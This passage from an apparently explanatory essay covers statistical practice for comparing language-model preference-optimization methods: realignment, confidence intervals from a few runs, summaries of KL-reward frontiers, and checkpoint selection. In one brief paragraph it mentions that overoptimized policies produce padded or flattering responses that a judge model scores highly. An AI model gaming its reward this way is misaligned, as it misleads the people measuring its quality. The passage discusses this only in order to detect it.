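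Realigned models shouldn't replace the fresh runs. They all come from one trained model, so an unlucky seed affects every point on the curve. The formula also assumes that training reached the optimal policy for its β, but real checkpoints may be well short of it. Liu and colleagues suggest using realignment to find promising β values and then retraining at those values. Realignment also isn't suitable for every method. SimPO's β, for example, doesn't set a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

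### Intervals from a few runs

A comparison that averages several runs should also show how much the average might change. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average curves looked like results from different algorithms, and a significance test gave p = 0.0016. They also criticize papers that report only the best few of many runs.

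In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and checked what researchers would have concluded from only a few of those runs. They recommend reporting bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the runs with replacement many times, averaging each sample and taking the middle 95% of the averages. Their intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

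Language-model researchers can't assume that ten runs will be enough. Ten runs on each of 26 games produce 260 scores from separate training runs, whereas testing one language model on 26 benchmarks produces 26 scores from a single training run. In a single-task example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), several kinds of 95% interval computed from ten runs missed the true average, and bootstrap intervals needed about 20 runs to be accurate.

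With three sweeps, an interval based on the t-distribution is safer than a bootstrap, and the plot should show all three curves so that readers don't have to rely on the interval. The plot should also say what any bands represent. Zheng and colleagues draw bands of one standard deviation around training curves from three seeds, which shows the spread well, but a 95% interval for their average would be about 2.5 times as wide.

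Some recent work on language models treats the training run as the unit of analysis. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) compares versions of reinforcement learning by resampling whole runs, and draws the same runs for both versions when the runs are paired. Hu and colleagues calculate t-intervals from three pairs of runs. Their controller beat a simpler one by 2.42 points, with an interval from 2.12 to 2.72. That implies the paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.12 points, far less than the spread in most of the experiments above. More runs are needed to confirm such a narrow interval from three pairs.

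Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes it less sensitive to unusual runs, which may be what a developer most needs to know about. With eight runs, two could collapse without lowering the interquartile mean. A preference-optimization paper that uses it should also report the worst run.

### Summarizing a frontier in a few numbers

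Readers will want a table as well as a plot. The earlier example, with curves R(d) = d(1 − 0.5 log d) for method A and R(d) = d(0.8 − 0.3 log d) for method B, shows how much the choice of summary matters.

| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at 4 nats | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| Gold reward at 16 nats | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| Peak gold reward | 1.36 | 1.59 |
| KL range within 5% of the peak (nats) | 3.6 to 13 | 14 to 50 |
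| Average gold reward from 0 to 9 nats | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Average gold reward from 0 to 25 nats | 1.21 | 1.39 |

Quality at a few fixed KLs is the easiest summary to interpret and test, but it leaves out the rest of the curve. Researchers should choose the KLs before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick the ones where their method leads.

Peak quality is a useful metric for a developer who can measure true quality often, but it doesn't show how far the policy had to move to reach the peak or how precisely training has to stop there.

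The wider the KL range in which a method stays near its peak, the less precisely its KL has to be controlled. B's range is 36 nats wide and A's is 9.5, but for both methods the upper end is 3.6 times the lower end. If √KL grows at the same rate for both, B stays near its peak for only about twice as many steps as A, even though its range is almost four times as wide. A method that never gets very good can also have a wide range, since a flat curve is always near its own peak.

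The area under the curve uses all the data. The last two rows divide it by the width of the range to give an average. But the result depends on where the range ends. A has the higher average when it ends at 9 nats, and B does when it ends at 25. The result also depends on the axis, since averaging over √KL instead of KL reduces B's lead on the longer range from 0.18 to 0.05. The area is useful only if the comparison fixes the range and the axis in advance, and if a developer might plausibly use any KL in that range.

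I would not rank methods by any one of these numbers.

### When curves cross or bands overlap

If the curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the paper should report which one has the higher reward in each KL range. Similarly, when Agarwal and colleagues plotted the share of runs above each score, the curves for competing algorithms often crossed several times.

The crossing point is uncertain. Suppose three pairs of sweeps cross at 5, 7 and 12 nats. The evidence favours one method below 5 nats and the other above 12, but it is unclear which is better in between. Even those limits are rough, since they come from only three pairs.

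Two methods can differ even when their bands overlap. Suppose one method wins 60% and the other 65%, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. Their 95% intervals overlap, running from 57.1 to 62.9 and from 62.1 to 67.9. But the standard error of the gap is 2.1 points, and the interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 9.2, which excludes zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise calculating an interval for the difference when individual intervals overlap.

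Lourie and colleagues suggest a rough rule for reading bands by eye. The evidence is weak if one band excludes the other method's estimate, fair if each band excludes the other's estimate, and strong if the bands don't overlap, provided the pattern holds over a substantial part of the curve. By that rule, the example with 60% and 65% would count as fair evidence if the same pattern held over a range of KL.

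The rule works best with bands that cover the whole curve at once. Ordinary 95% intervals apply to one KL value at a time. If a plot had ten independent points, at least one interval would miss the true value 40% of the time. Neighbouring points on a frontier aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. A simple solution is to choose five KL values in advance and use a 99% interval at each, which gives at least 95% confidence in all five together.

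If the interval for the gap includes zero, the paper can still report how large a difference is consistent with the data. Knowing that the methods differ by at most 3 points between 2 and 10 nats may be enough for a developer to choose the cheaper one. An interval from −8 to 10 points means the experiment was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction.

### Measuring true quality without a gold model

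There is no gold reward to plot outside synthetic experiments, and people can't judge hundreds of checkpoints. A team can instead plot the full curves using a judge model that wasn't used in training, then ask people to compare the two methods at a few KL values.

With five KL values, three pairs of sweeps and 100 prompts, this takes 1,500 human comparisons. For a win rate near 50%, the 300 comparisons at each KL value give a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points if all the prompts are different, and differences between training runs can increase it. This is precise enough to reveal a serious mistake by the judge model, but not to show which of two closely matched methods is better.

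The team should check the judge against human ratings separately at low and high KL. A judge that agrees with people about ordinary responses may still give high scores to padded or flattering responses from an overoptimized policy. If human ratings fall where the judge's scores keep rising, the judge's curve beyond that point isn't evidence of true quality.

A gold-model experiment remains useful as a separate test because the researchers know which reward defines success. But the gold and proxy models may share biases that people don't have. A method that wins in both kinds of experiment has much better support than one that wins in only one.

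### Choosing the checkpoint is part of the method

A developer releases one checkpoint, so users never see a frontier. Comparing single checkpoints is therefore realistic if the comparison includes the way the developer would choose that checkpoint.

Suppose three runs of method A have peak win rates of 66, 65 and 67%, but a practical selection rule picks checkpoints that win 60, 64 and 56%. Three runs of method B peak at 63, 63 and 64%, and the rule picks checkpoints that win 62, 63 and 62%. A's average peak is 2.7 points higher, yet a developer would get 60.0% on average from A and 62.3% from B. A reaches higher win rates on its frontier, but developers using this rule can't reliably find the checkpoints that achieve them.

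A paper should specify a rule for selecting checkpoints before scoring, apply it to every fresh run, and report the average and worst results alongside the best. The rule can use only information a developer would have, such as a few hundred judged responses at each checkpoint. Different methods may need different rules. For example, if a remedy makes quality level off instead of falling, taking the last checkpoint may work well for it and badly for DPO. When they do, the paper should show both methods under each rule so readers can tell whether the gain comes from the training or the selection.

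Agarwal and colleagues found a case where the choice of which score to report changed which algorithm looked better. Some papers on Atari games reported the highest score reached during training, and others reported the score at the end. CURL had appeared better than an older algorithm, DER, partly because CURL's published results used the highest score. Scored the same way, DER did far better than those published results.
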